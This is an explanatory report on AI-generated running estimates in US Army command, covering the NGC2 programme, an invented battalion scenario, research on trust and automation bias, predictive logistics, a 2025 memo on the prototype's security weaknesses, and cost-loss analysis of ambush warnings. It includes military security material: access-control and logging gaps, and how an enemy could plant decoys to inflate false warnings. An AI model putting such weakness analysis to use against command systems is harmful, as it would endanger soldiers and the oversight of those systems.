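# AI running estimates in military command: how commanders and staffs use them, and what trials with soldiers show about trust and reliance

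## What a running estimate is, and what trust and reliance mean

A running estimate is a military staff's continuously updated judgement of how an operation is going and whether the next one can go ahead. The staff are the officers and sergeants who collect reports for a commander, work out what they mean and give advice. Software now does part of that work. It can plot where enemy vehicles probably are, project where they will go next, or calculate when a battalion will run out of fuel. The term "machine estimate" covers all such output. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built an early example, RAID, between 2004 and 2008. The US Army is now building such tools into Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a programme that puts command software, data and communications on one shared platform.

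An officer can err by following a machine estimate that is wrong or by not following one that is right. Anyone who gives such software to a headquarters needs to know how often each error happens.

### Who keeps an estimate and what goes into it

The official American definition of a running estimate, from the Army's doctrine publication ADP 5-0 (2019), is "the continuous assessment of the current situation" to determine whether the operation "is proceeding according to the commander's intent" and whether "planned future operations are supportable". Commander's intent is the commander's own short statement of what the operation should achieve. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, quotes this definition (LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations).

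Staffs divide their running estimates by section or by warfighting function, a grouping such as intelligence or logistics, according to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022). In a battalion, the intelligence officer (S-2) keeps one on the enemy, the operations officer (S-3) on the progress of the fight, the logistics officer (S-4) on fuel, ammunition and repairs, and the personnel officer (S-1) on people. The chaplain also keeps one. The U.S. Army's *Modification of the planning process for sustainers part 2* includes religious support in its minimum list for a battalion, along with logistics and personnel.

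The Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, lists the contents of a running estimate, and Villanueva and colleagues reproduce the list. It includes facts and assumptions, the state of friendly units down to two levels below, enemy activity, civilians, and conclusions and recommendations, each with its risk. Most of the raw material comes from subordinate units' reports, so a late or sloppy report undermines any conclusion based on it. The Company Leader's *Operationalizing the Battle Staff in Garrison* (2019) attributes most of the friction that brigades experience at the National Training Center, the Army's large training area in California, to reporting, though this is an experienced officer's impression and not a measurement.

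Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, argue that modern operations have become too complex and fast for one person to understand alone, so commanders depend heavily on their staffs for analysis and recommendations. They give the 1982 battle of Goose Green in the Falklands as an example of an estimate that broke down. The British plan had underestimated the Argentine defenders, and once the fighting began, poor communications and confusion made it hard to judge how the attack was going.

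### An hour in an invented battalion

An imaginary battalion of three armoured companies attacks towards a bridge at 6:00 and is due to drive another twenty kilometres beyond it in the afternoon. The intelligence officer estimates that ten enemy armoured vehicles are at the bridge and six more are in a village to the north, half an hour's drive away, and assumes the six will stay there. The operations officer expects Company A to reach the bridge by 6:45. The logistics officer has fuel for eight hours of driving on roads, enough for the attack and the afternoon.

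At 6:15 a drone over the bridge finds four vehicles, not ten. The count is a fact, but the staff have to judge what it means. The other vehicles may have withdrawn, or they may be in a wood on the near bank. The intelligence officer recommends that Company A scout the wood before it crosses open ground. That adds ten minutes, so the operations officer moves the arrival time to 6:55.

At 6:30 Company A finds the road cratered and crosses the fields instead, which delays its arrival to 7:10. Heavy vehicles burn more fuel on soft ground, so the logistics officer cuts his fuel estimate from eight hours to five. He tells the commander that the attack can still go ahead, but the afternoon move can't unless fuel trucks set out by 9:00.

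At 6:40 Company B sees six vehicles leaving the northern village. They could reach the bridge at about 7:10, the same time as Company A. The operations officer recommends sending Company C, the reserve, to block the northern road, but warns that if there are enemy vehicles in the wood after all, the battalion will have nothing left to send. The commander agrees at 6:43. At 7:00 Company C gets a clear look at the column and sees two armoured vehicles escorting four supply trucks, all driving away. The staff were wrong, but their advice was sensible given what they knew at 6:40.

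### The complaint about raw data

A weaker staff would have told the same commander at 6:30 that fuel stood at 62 per cent. Villanueva and colleagues complain that staffs often brief a combat-power percentage, a count of working vehicles or a quantity of supplies and think they have given the commander what he needs, when the numbers have no connection to the operation. They compare the task to addition. If the facts are two, four and three, the commander wants the total, nine. The staff should keep its calculations available so that others can check them.

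They offer several reasons. Junior staff may not know the context of the operation, and some commanders cannot or will not say what information they need. The standard templates also put conclusions and recommendations last, where they become an afterthought. Many headquarters update their estimates only once or twice a day, to fit the meeting schedule, which is too seldom for a commander whose picture of the situation changed three times before seven in the morning.

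The complaint probably describes a real and common problem, but the size of that problem is unknown. Three of the paper's authors are majors who observe and coach division staffs in the Army's Mission Command Training Program, according to their biographies in *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), a republication of the paper. One of them has taken part in or watched more than twenty of the Army's simulated command-post exercises. But the paper doesn't count good and bad estimates, and it carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the Army's. *Communicate Your Staff Estimates in the Language of Risk* (From the Green Notebook, 2024) gives a similar account, from officers who had sat through planning sessions and heard little useful information from many of the staff.

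Estimate software that only puts more numbers on more screens will make the problem worse. If the software supplies conclusions instead, it takes over the part that staffs apparently do badly, but the commander then needs some way to check them, and a program may be harder to question than a logistics officer.

### What each level of command decides

Echelons are the Army's levels of command. A machine estimate that is useful at one echelon can be useless at another, because commanders at different echelons make different decisions over different time spans. The figures below are rules of thumb.

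| Echelon | Soldiers | Typical decisions | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 100 to 200 | Which platoon moves and which covers it; when to open fire or pull back | Minutes to an hour or two |
| Battalion | 500 to 1,000 | Which company leads; when to send in the reserve | Several hours, up to a day |
| Brigade | 3,000 to 5,000 | Which battalion makes the main attack; who gets the artillery, drones and engineers | One to two days |
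| Division | 10,000 to 20,000 | Which brigade fights where and when; targets for long-range weapons; when a worn-out brigade comes out of the line | Two to four days |

A corps directs several divisions. These spans vary with the fighting. According to doctrine quoted in a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on division meetings, a commander may want an update on plans every day early in an operation and only every three days later on.

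Suppose a machine estimate puts an enemy tank platoon at a crossroads, based on a report that is twenty minutes old. At twenty kilometres an hour, the platoon could be almost seven kilometres away by now. That error is small on a division's map, but a company commander's whole fight may fit inside three kilometres, so for him the estimate may put the platoon in the wrong valley. He can also observe the area himself. The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022) notes that subordinates often understand the local situation better than their commanders do, and often spot trouble or opportunity before a higher staff does. An officer near the front who overrules the software may know something that it has no data on.

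### Four things a machine can offer

In the invented battalion, software could have helped in four different ways, and they call for different kinds of checking.

An AI running estimate can report the present, for example with a map showing four enemy vehicles at the bridge. Much of such a map is inference, since the software may also place vehicles that no sensor can currently see, but somebody can go and check. A prediction concerns what comes next, for example, that the six vehicles in the north will reach the bridge at 7:10, or that the fuel will last five hours. Nobody can check the arrival time in advance, but by 7:10 everyone will know whether it was right. A recommendation is advice to act, such as sending Company C north. It is much harder to score, because the battalion never finds out what would have happened if Company C had stayed put. An order drafted for signature turns the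 advice into text that names units, routes and times, ready to send once the commander approves. It contains the report, the prediction and the recommendation, but a commander in a hurry may read only the last line.

*Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. These functions loosely match the four outputs. A drafted order stops just short of control, as long as the person who signs it understands what they are approving. Madison and colleagues draw on the debate over autonomous weapons, where one premise is that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not exercising acceptable control. They worry that AI recommendations in command posts could reduce human oversight in the same way.

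Another difference is whether anyone sees the output before it takes effect. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players, none of them soldiers, who competed in teams with AI agents. For some questions, a team had to decide beforehand whether to let its AI answer unseen. For others, it read the AI's suggestion and then chose an answer. Teams could mute an AI on the first kind of question and still consult it on the second. A headquarters can likewise let software update the shared map automatically or have an officer approve each change. It may make sense to automate updates for friendly vehicles and require approval for enemy ones.

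### Trust and reliance

Trust is what an officer thinks of the software, and reliance is how the officer acts on its output, whether by following, changing, checking or ignoring it. Lee and See separated the two, which researchers had previously treated as one, using a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In that chain, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A logistics officer expresses trust when he says that the fuel forecast is usually good, and relies on the forecast when he holds back the fuel trucks because of it.

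Calibrated trust matches how dependable the system is for the task and conditions. If a fuel forecast is accurate on roads but too low in mud, a logistics officer with calibrated trust uses it unchanged for a road march and adds a margin for muddy fields. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add that trust can be too coarse. An officer who gives the whole system a single rating will probably trust its guesses about the enemy too much and its fuel calculations too little.

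The terms for poor reliance date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning neglect. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), from the Army Research Laboratory, uses both terms. Lee and See give a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and went off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, and some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

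In a command post, overreliance means following a wrong machine estimate when available evidence or a reasonable check would have shown the error. It would have been overreliance if the software had projected that the six northern vehicles would stay in their village, and the intelligence officer had left them there on the map after Company B radioed that they were moving. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a simpler test, under which anyone who accepts incorrect advice over-relies. That test suits a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answer, but in battle it would count the commander who sent Company C north at 6:43 as over-relying, even though he had no way of knowing better.

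Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring a machine estimate that is right and would have improved the decision. The logistics officer does this if he dismisses a correct five-hour forecast because eight hours was fine on the last exercise, and the tanks stop in the afternoon. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and even decent software can produce mostly false alarms when the event it warns of is rare. Suppose a system warns of every enemy counterattack but also gives a warning in ten of every hundred quiet hours. If counterattacks come in two hours out of a hundred, roughly ten of every twelve warnings are false. A tired night shift will start to ignore all of them, including the two correct ones.

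Automation bias is a tendency in the person and one source of overreliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available, as the intelligence officer did despite Company B's radio call. In a less obvious form, the officer would stop looking for such evidence and never ask Company B.

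Trust and reliance usually move together, but either can occur without the other. An operations officer may doubt the software's prediction and still act on it because he has three minutes and no other basis for a decision, or because he has orders to use the tool. Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" as voluntary, so an officer under such orders falls outside their basic case, and his compliance is weak evidence of what he thinks. Lee and See describe operators who trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A battalion commander under fire may trust a planning tool but decide without it because it needs ten minutes of typing. A shortage of time can therefore raise or lower reliance without changing trust.

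Asking officers in a questionnaire how much they trust a system does not show whether they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments that measured this behavior objectively and found 22, of which 20 used novices.

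## How a machine estimate is made and reaches each level of command

A machine estimate begins with an observation, such as a drone's video of a vehicle or a sergeant's count of artillery shells. Radios carry the observation to a computer, where software combines it with other reports. A model then produces a conclusion, which an officer sees on a screen and uses to decide what to do. The Army wants NGC2 to do all of this for units from company to corps. Soldiers already use some parts of the system, and others are only planned.

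### Four layers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes NGC2 in *Army Modernization* (2026) as having four layers. The transport layer moves data between users over satellite links and several kinds of radio. The infrastructure layer consists of computers and storage, some in a distant cloud and some with the troops, so that a unit can keep working when it loses its connection to the cloud. The data layer gives all the applications a common source of information. The application layer is the software that soldiers see, including the common operating picture, which is a shared map of terrain and enemy positions.

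The Army's older command systems kept their data separate. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division has tested NGC2 since 2025, considers the merging of that data one of the biggest changes for his division (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*). He expects the division to add and drop applications all the time, because each new one can read the data already there.

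For fiscal year 2026 the Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2. GAO breaks this down into $1,742 million for transport, $1,211 million for infrastructure, $215 million for applications and $140 million for data. The first two categories, which cover radios, computers and their support, make up almost nine-tenths of the request. The software that produces the estimates is a small part of it, but a battalion needs working radios to use that software.

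### The firms and the June 2026 decision

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, an agreement worth about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Its partners included Palantir, Microsoft, Govini and Striveworks, as Inside Defense reported in *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* reports that Lockheed Martin received a separate agreement to build a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division, on top of radios and computers the division already had.

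The U.S. Army tested the two versions in parallel for most of a year. On 22 June 2026 it announced a single "common data layer baseline" for both divisions, with Anduril in the lead. The baseline combines three products, described in *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization* (Bennet, 2026). Anduril's Lattice connects data, applications and AI models. Palantir's Foundry holds the data in the cloud. Raft's platform converts data between formats and keeps registries of the available data and services. Lockheed Martin still leads the work of fitting the whole system to the 25th Infantry Division, though DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) describes the firm as sidelined.

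The Army based the decision on ten months of exercises and feedback from both divisions. Its announcement doesn't compare the accuracy or reliability of the two data layers, so an outsider can't tell whether the Army chose the better one. The divisions may still use different applications.

On 30 September 2026, the Army awarded Anduril a contract to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands Army units across the Pacific (Military Times, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). The contract starts at $162.8 million and could reach $1.8 billion over five years. The Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

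The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032. But GAO found no schedule showing which units would receive it each year after 2027, and no cost estimate for the whole effort. The head of the formation responsible for fielding NGC2 said in October that the timing depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

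### From a drone to a commander's screen

Suppose a drone, rather than Company B, had spotted the invented battalion's northern column of two armoured vehicles and four supply trucks, and the report had travelled through a system like NGC2.

In the first step, recognition, a model compares the shapes in the drone's video with examples from its training and labels each one. The 4th Infantry Division has trained models to do this with sensor data and to nominate targets, and the commander then decides whether to order a fire mission (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). In dust and poor light, the model might label all six vehicles as armoured. It can also miss a column because it never receives the video. In July 2026 soldiers of the division were flying new drones that had no connection to NGC2 (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril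 contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). A soldier would have had to pass on anything those drones detected.

The report then has to travel over a network, and Ellis described commanders choosing between low-orbit satellites and 5G according to the risk that day. Jamming or a broken antenna can delay a report until the column has turned off the road. If the report never arrives, the map shows an empty road, just as it would if somebody had checked the road and found nothing. According to GAO, an Army test report on an exercise in early 2026 called the transport layer resilient and effective, but added that the exercise had not stressed it to its full capacity. Later exercises that year added electronic attack, and soldiers still had connection problems in July.

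In the data layer, software converts the report into a common format that records what was seen, where and when. It also has to determine whether the six vehicles on the road are the same six that the intelligence officer had already placed in the village. If it wrongly treats them as two groups, the battalion may see twelve enemy vehicles where there are six. Repeating a report can also make it look more certain than it is. A model may have assigned only a 60 per cent probability that the vehicles were armoured, but an intelligence summary lists them as "six armoured vehicles". If another unit's software then counts the summary as a second sighting, the two reports seem to confirm each other, even though both come from the same doubtful label.

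Colonel Tyler Olsen, who heads a requirements division for Army command and control, is more confident. In *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (2026), he says the data layer removes noise and confirms accuracy. Software can reject an impossible grid reference or flag an old report, but it can't discover that a reported armoured vehicle is really a truck unless another sensor or a person checks.

Such checks fell short on Advana, a Pentagon platform that pooled data from 437 financial and other systems. Auditors found that the office in charge had connected 78 of 387 source systems without data-sharing agreements and had no validation checks to ensure that incoming data were accurate and complete, according to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues*. The office rejected ten of the auditors' twelve recommendations. Like Advana, NGC2 draws on many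 sources that different organisations own, but the audit did not cover NGC2 or battlefield data.

Next, a model uses the sighting to make a prediction. It might calculate from the column's speed and the road network that six armoured vehicles will reach the bridge at 7:10. RAID also estimated the enemy's next moves. How much a model can do depends on where it runs. Colonel Chris Anderson, the Army's project manager for data and AI, told Heininger that storage and computing hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". A division's computers may therefore produce a different estimate from a company's, or the company may have no model at all.

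A model's estimates also depend on its training data. In 2025 Ellis hoped to use data from a brigade at the US southwest border to train some of the division's models, including ones that help to recognise targets, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform*. But a model trained mostly on civilian vehicles in a desert may do badly with armoured columns in a forest, and the officer looking at its output won't know what it was trained on.

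The display can then hide any remaining uncertainty. The model may have calculated an arrival between 7:05 and 7:40 and a 60 per cent chance that the vehicles are armoured, but the commander sees only six red symbols and "7:10". A designer could show the range and the age of the sighting, though this would crowd the screen more. Olsen describes the NGC2 dashboards in some detail, but not how they show uncertainty.

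When the commander sends Company C north, he is acting on information that brigade and division can also see. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division's NGC2 network had more than 2,500 devices, according to Military Times, so a false symbol can spread widely. A second opinion is also less useful on a shared network. Suppose that the battalion's and the brigade's intelligence officers each misread one report in ten. If they work independently, both will misread the same report about one time in a hundred, and a disagreement will often expose the error. If both copy the label from one data layer with the same error rate, they will both be wrong one time in ten and will never disagree. Real staffs were never fully independent, since they often read the same reports. A shared layer also spreads corrections as quickly as errors, which may outweigh the loss of independent checks if people make the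 corrections.

That depends on the last step, feedback. At 7:00 Company C sees the supply trucks, and somebody has to tell the system. A company commander who is relieved to find no tanks may not bother to edit a map. The false symbols could then stay on every screen, and if developers later train the model on the morning's data, it will learn that those trucks were armoured vehicles. Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the Army's command-and-control portfolio, told Heininger that the Army wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune models near the front. That was still an aim in 2025. Fine-tuning near the front would make careful corrections more important.

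### Forecasting fuel and ammunition

Predictive logistics means forecasting what a unit will need before it asks. The simplest version is based only on how fast the unit uses supplies and what it plans to do.

Suppose the invented battalion holds 40,000 litres of fuel and burns 8,000 litres an hour when driving across fields. Taking the bridge will need four hours of driving if the enemy fights for it, and the afternoon move will need another two. The attack would then use 32,000 litres and leave 8,000, but the move needs 16,000. The software therefore forecasts a shortfall of 8,000 litres and recommends sending fuel trucks before the afternoon. A forecast for artillery shells works the same way, with rounds per fire mission in place of litres per hour.

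The software then tests the plan against other things the enemy might do. If the enemy abandons the bridge, the attack takes two hours and uses 16,000 litres, and the battalion can complete the afternoon move with 8,000 litres to spare. If the software simulates a hundred battles and the enemy fights for the bridge in seventy of them, it will report a 70 per cent chance of running short of fuel. That figure depends mostly on how somebody programmed the simulated enemy to behave. A planner who expects the enemy to withdraw could get 20 per cent from the same fuel data. A logistics officer can check the fuel figures, but he has to ask the intelligence officer whether the enemy is that likely to fight for the bridge.

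Late reports can make a running estimate seriously wrong. Suppose Company A uses a third of the battalion's fuel and last reported three hours ago. Unless the software allows for the delay, it will count as available 8,000 litres that the company has already burnt, and nobody will know that the reserve for the end of the day is gone.

NGC2 already uses live logistics data and simulated enemy actions to predict needs for ammunition, fuel, maintenance and medical support, according to *New US Army software predicts ammo and fuel needs*, a news summary from Briefly. In *Accelerating Transformation*, Marino (2026) describes a promotional video from an October 2025 conference which claimed that part of the 4th Infantry Division was already fielding predictive logistics systems. But Olsen wrote in January 2026 that NGC2's role in predictive logistics was "still in development". Olsen's account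 seems more reliable, because the video's makers had more reason to exaggerate progress than he had to understate it.

Olsen's sample message for a commander forecasts that "Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours" and recommends moving fuel to a particular place in advance. Villanueva and colleagues want staffs to provide this kind of conclusion instead of raw numbers. But the forecast gives no range, and it assumes that consumption will continue at its current rate. A change in the enemy's behaviour could make that assumption wrong within minutes. Olsen adds that early experiments show such tools can speed up decisions and improve planning, provided that units send timely and reliable data. He gives no figures for how close the forecasts came to what units actually used.

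The Army lacks central databases with standard data entry for fuel, water and ammunition, according to *Army Sustainment Enterprise's Delayed Approach to Data Modernization*. In one of its examples, a brigade of the 4th Infantry Division collects fuel and water data differently from a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division. A model trained on one brigade's records may make errors when it is used on the other's.

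Work on artillery ammunition is further along because the guns' own software already handles the data. In an exercise in August 2025, a corps logistics staff linked the Army's older artillery system to experimental logistics tools from Palantir, Govini and Rune Technologies. The U.S. Army's *From Reactive to Proactive* reports that an earlier attempt had a technical problem, but that this time the connection lasted for the whole exercise. This is a modest but necessary step, showing that the data can reach the tools.

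Olsen argues that logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI because its decisions concern supplies rather than lethal action. A fuel forecast is also easy to check by evening. But tanks that run out of fuel in front of the enemy are in serious danger. Officers who have seen NGC2 forecast fuel correctly for a month may also start to trust its enemy symbols.

### What officers at each echelon see

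A company commander sees NGC2 on a phone-sized device or a tablet. At the July 2026 exercise, soldiers' tablets displayed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Platoons had trained earlier that year with the Android Team Awareness Kit, a map application. Ellis said an earlier version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pushed the vendors to change it. Some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use the tablets.

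Information about higher headquarters is less complete and comes mostly from the artillery. The Artillery Execution Suite, an NGC2 application, carries fire missions from the division's targeting staff down to the sergeant in charge of a single howitzer. Battalion and brigade staffs outside the artillery appear much less often in the Army's accounts.

| Echelon | Documented use | Intended or poorly documented |
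|---|---|---|
| Company | Live map of friendly forces, vehicles and buildings | Forecasts of the company's own fuel and ammunition |
| Battalion | Digital fire missions in artillery units | Combined estimates of enemy movement, fuel and repairs |
| Brigade | Command software in vehicles and sensor networks, as claimed for a brigade in Korea | Forecasts that help to choose which battalion gets supplies or support |
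| Division | Target nominations by AI; software for artillery and airspace | Plans tested against simulated enemy actions; supply forecasts for all brigades |

The right-hand column combines the Army's stated aims with the decisions each echelon has to make, so it isn't a list of features the Army has promised. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directs the Army's work on future command and control, told Heininger in December 2025 that the Army was still working out which AI tools each echelon needs.

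Higher headquarters will probably get the software first. Welch told DefenseScoop that it is easier to provide data and applications to higher echelons than to provide lower ones with the radios and small computers they need. A division could then see a forecast of a company's fuel before the company commander does, even though the commander is best placed to notice errors in it.

### The September 2025 security memo

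An enemy or a disloyal user inside the system could also alter an estimate on purpose. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the early NGC2 prototype, warned in an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025 that the prototype offered little protection against this. Chiulli wrote the memo about two months after Anduril won its agreement. Breaking Defense reported it first, and Reuters, which then saw a copy, described it in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

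Chiulli found that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 flaws each that still needed assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint in the memo about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

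For a running estimate, the missing log may be as serious as the open access. If an enemy tank company disappears from the map, the intelligence officer needs a log to find out whether a sensor, a model, a colleague or an intruder removed it.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it doesn't address the memo's complaints about outside applications and about access across the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the vendor sort the flaws by urgency and reduce the risk. He added that they had resolved most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to the Particle.news digest *Army Memo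 Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

By August 2026 the Army was describing a stricter process. Welch told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defences alongside the exercises for a year. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked for an intrusion.

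These measures address the complaint about unchecked applications fairly directly. It is harder to judge whether the Army has fixed access control and logging, because the assurances come from the Army and its vendors, who haven't published an independent test of either. The memo describes a prototype that was two months old, so it isn't a fair description of NGC2 today. Automatic isolation can also cause problems in battle. For example, isolating the application that forecasts fuel would immediately leave the logistics officer without a forecast, and he would have to calculate fuel needs himself.

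## When a commander should act on a machine estimate

A machine estimate can be wrong even when the network works and nobody has tampered with it, so a commander needs a rule for when to act on one. Weather forecasters have the same problem and often use the cost-loss model, a simple method that compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent.

### A warning of an ambush

The numbers in this example are invented. A battalion sends supply convoys along many routes, and the enemy lays ambushes on 10 per cent of the routes. Software that searches drone video warns of 80 per cent of the ambushes, but it also gives false warnings on 15 per cent of the safe routes.

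Out of 1,000 routes, 100 have an ambush, and the software warns of 80 of those. It also warns of an ambush on 135 of the 900 safe routes. Of the 215 warnings, 80 are right, so the chance of an ambush on a route with a warning is 37 per cent. On a route without a warning, the chance is 20 in 785, or 2.5 per cent.

A commander can be right to act on a warning even though most warnings are false. Suppose a detour means a loss of 1 unit in time and fuel, an ambush means a loss of 5, and the detour always avoids the ambush. If the chance of an ambush is p, the average loss is 5p from driving on and 1 from taking the detour. The two are equal when p is 20 per cent, so the commander should take the detour whenever the chance is higher, as it is at 37 per cent.

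As a general rule, a commander should act when the estimated probability of a loss exceeds the cost of acting divided by the size of the loss. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy, pricing an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three lost sheep at $600. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeded 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his cries could then have been false.

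Over the 1,000 routes, a commander who follows every warning has a total loss of 315: 215 from detours, and 100 from the 20 ambushes that the software missed. The total loss is 500 for a commander who ignores the software and 1,000 for one who takes a detour every time.

People often act on some warnings and ignore others. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes probability matching, in which someone who thinks 80 per cent of alarms are true responds to about 80 per cent of them. A convoy commander who takes the detour on a random 37 per cent of warnings loses an average of 1.54 per warning, compared with 1 if he always takes it. In Manzey and colleagues' laboratory experiments, which had 256 participants in all, most people ignored a substantial number of alarms when half or fewer were true. They ignored far fewer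 when they could check the alarms against other data.

Checking is often the best choice in the convoy example too. If a second drone can fly the route and reliably find any ambush, the commander needs to take the detour only 37 per cent of the time, when the drone finds one. Including a loss of 0.2 for the delay each time, the average loss is 0.57, well below the loss of 1 from always taking the detour.

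These calculations minimise the average loss, but a commander may care more about avoiding several losses close together. A battalion might survive one ambush in a month but not three. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a case in which a damaging frost comes on one day in thirty and protection costs a tenth of the damage. The forecaster should accept false alarms on 8 per cent of frost-free days to minimise the average loss, but on 23 per cent to limit the damage in an unusually bad month. By the same logic, a battalion that might not survive several losses close together should set its threshold for taking a detour below a 20 per cent chance of ambush.

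How likely an ambush is after a warning also depends on the sector. In a quiet sector, where only 2 per cent of routes have ambushes, a warning from the same software means a 10 per cent chance of one, and the convoy should drive on. A battalion that moves there from a dangerous sector would have to stop acting on warnings, even though it had been right to act on them the week before.

### When the enemy triggers the warnings

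Unlike frost, an enemy can react to forecasts. If he works out what the software looks for, he can plant it, perhaps by parking wrecked cars beside roads where nobody is waiting in ambush. Suppose this raises false warnings from 15 to 40 per cent of safe routes. For every 1,000 routes, the software now gives 360 false warnings and still 80 true ones, so a warning means an 18 per cent chance of an ambush. That is below the 20 per cent needed to justify a detour. A commander who keeps following every warning loses 540 per 1,000 routes, more than if he had switched the software off.

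A formula in Stephenson's paper gives the point at which that happens. With these costs and this rate of ambushes, the share of ambushes that trigger a warning has to be at least 2.25 times the share of safe routes that do. The ratio started at 5.3, and the enemy has pushed it down to 2. False warnings on 36 per cent of safe routes would have been enough to bring it below 2.25.

The result is sensitive to the loss assigned to each outcome. If the loss from an ambush is set at 6 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 17 per cent and the detour is worth it again. Commanders won't know these losses precisely, so they shouldn't treat 18 and 20 per cent as very different. A warning at 18 per cent is still a good reason to send the second drone, which brings the average loss to 0.38, compared with 0.91 for driving on unchecked.

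Nobody tells the commander when the false-warning rate changes, and the screen shows the same symbol as before. Convoys that take the detour never learn whether there was an ambush on the original route, so a battalion that obeys every warning gets no evidence that the warnings have become less reliable. Somebody has to check a sample of the warned routes, even when the convoy is right to take the detour.

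*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) explains the same weakness more broadly. It treats AI as a way to produce statistical predictions more easily, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. The abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), adds that data and judgement will therefore become attractive targets. In the convoy example, the enemy attacks the data without needing access to the battalion's computers.

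### Two warnings from one source

Suppose that brigade headquarters also sees a warning for the same route. If brigade uses a different drone and a different model, and its errors are independent of the battalion's, both systems will give warnings for 64 of the 100 ambushes but for only about 20 of the 900 safe routes. Two warnings then mean a 76 per cent chance of an ambush. If both screens show the output of one model, the second warning adds no information and the chance is still 37 per cent.

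The two cases look identical to the officers involved. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) quotes Army doctrine, which describes the common operating picture as "based on common data and information shared by more than one command". Such a system should therefore produce agreement between echelons whether or not the data are right.

Misreading the agreement between the two screens makes no difference when a detour is available, because a probability of 37 per cent already justifies one. It matters when the precaution is more disruptive. If there is only one road and the alternative is to cancel the convoy, at a loss of 3, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. An officer who treats the two screens as independent sources will cancel, and a battalion will go without fuel because of a warning that was probably false.

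If only one of two independent systems warns, the chance falls to 12 per cent and the convoy can drive on. If the enemy has raised the rate of false warnings to 40 per cent on both systems, two independent warnings still mean a 31 per cent chance, which is enough for a detour. But the systems are independent only if the enemy has to fool each one separately, and a row of wrecked cars might fool both.

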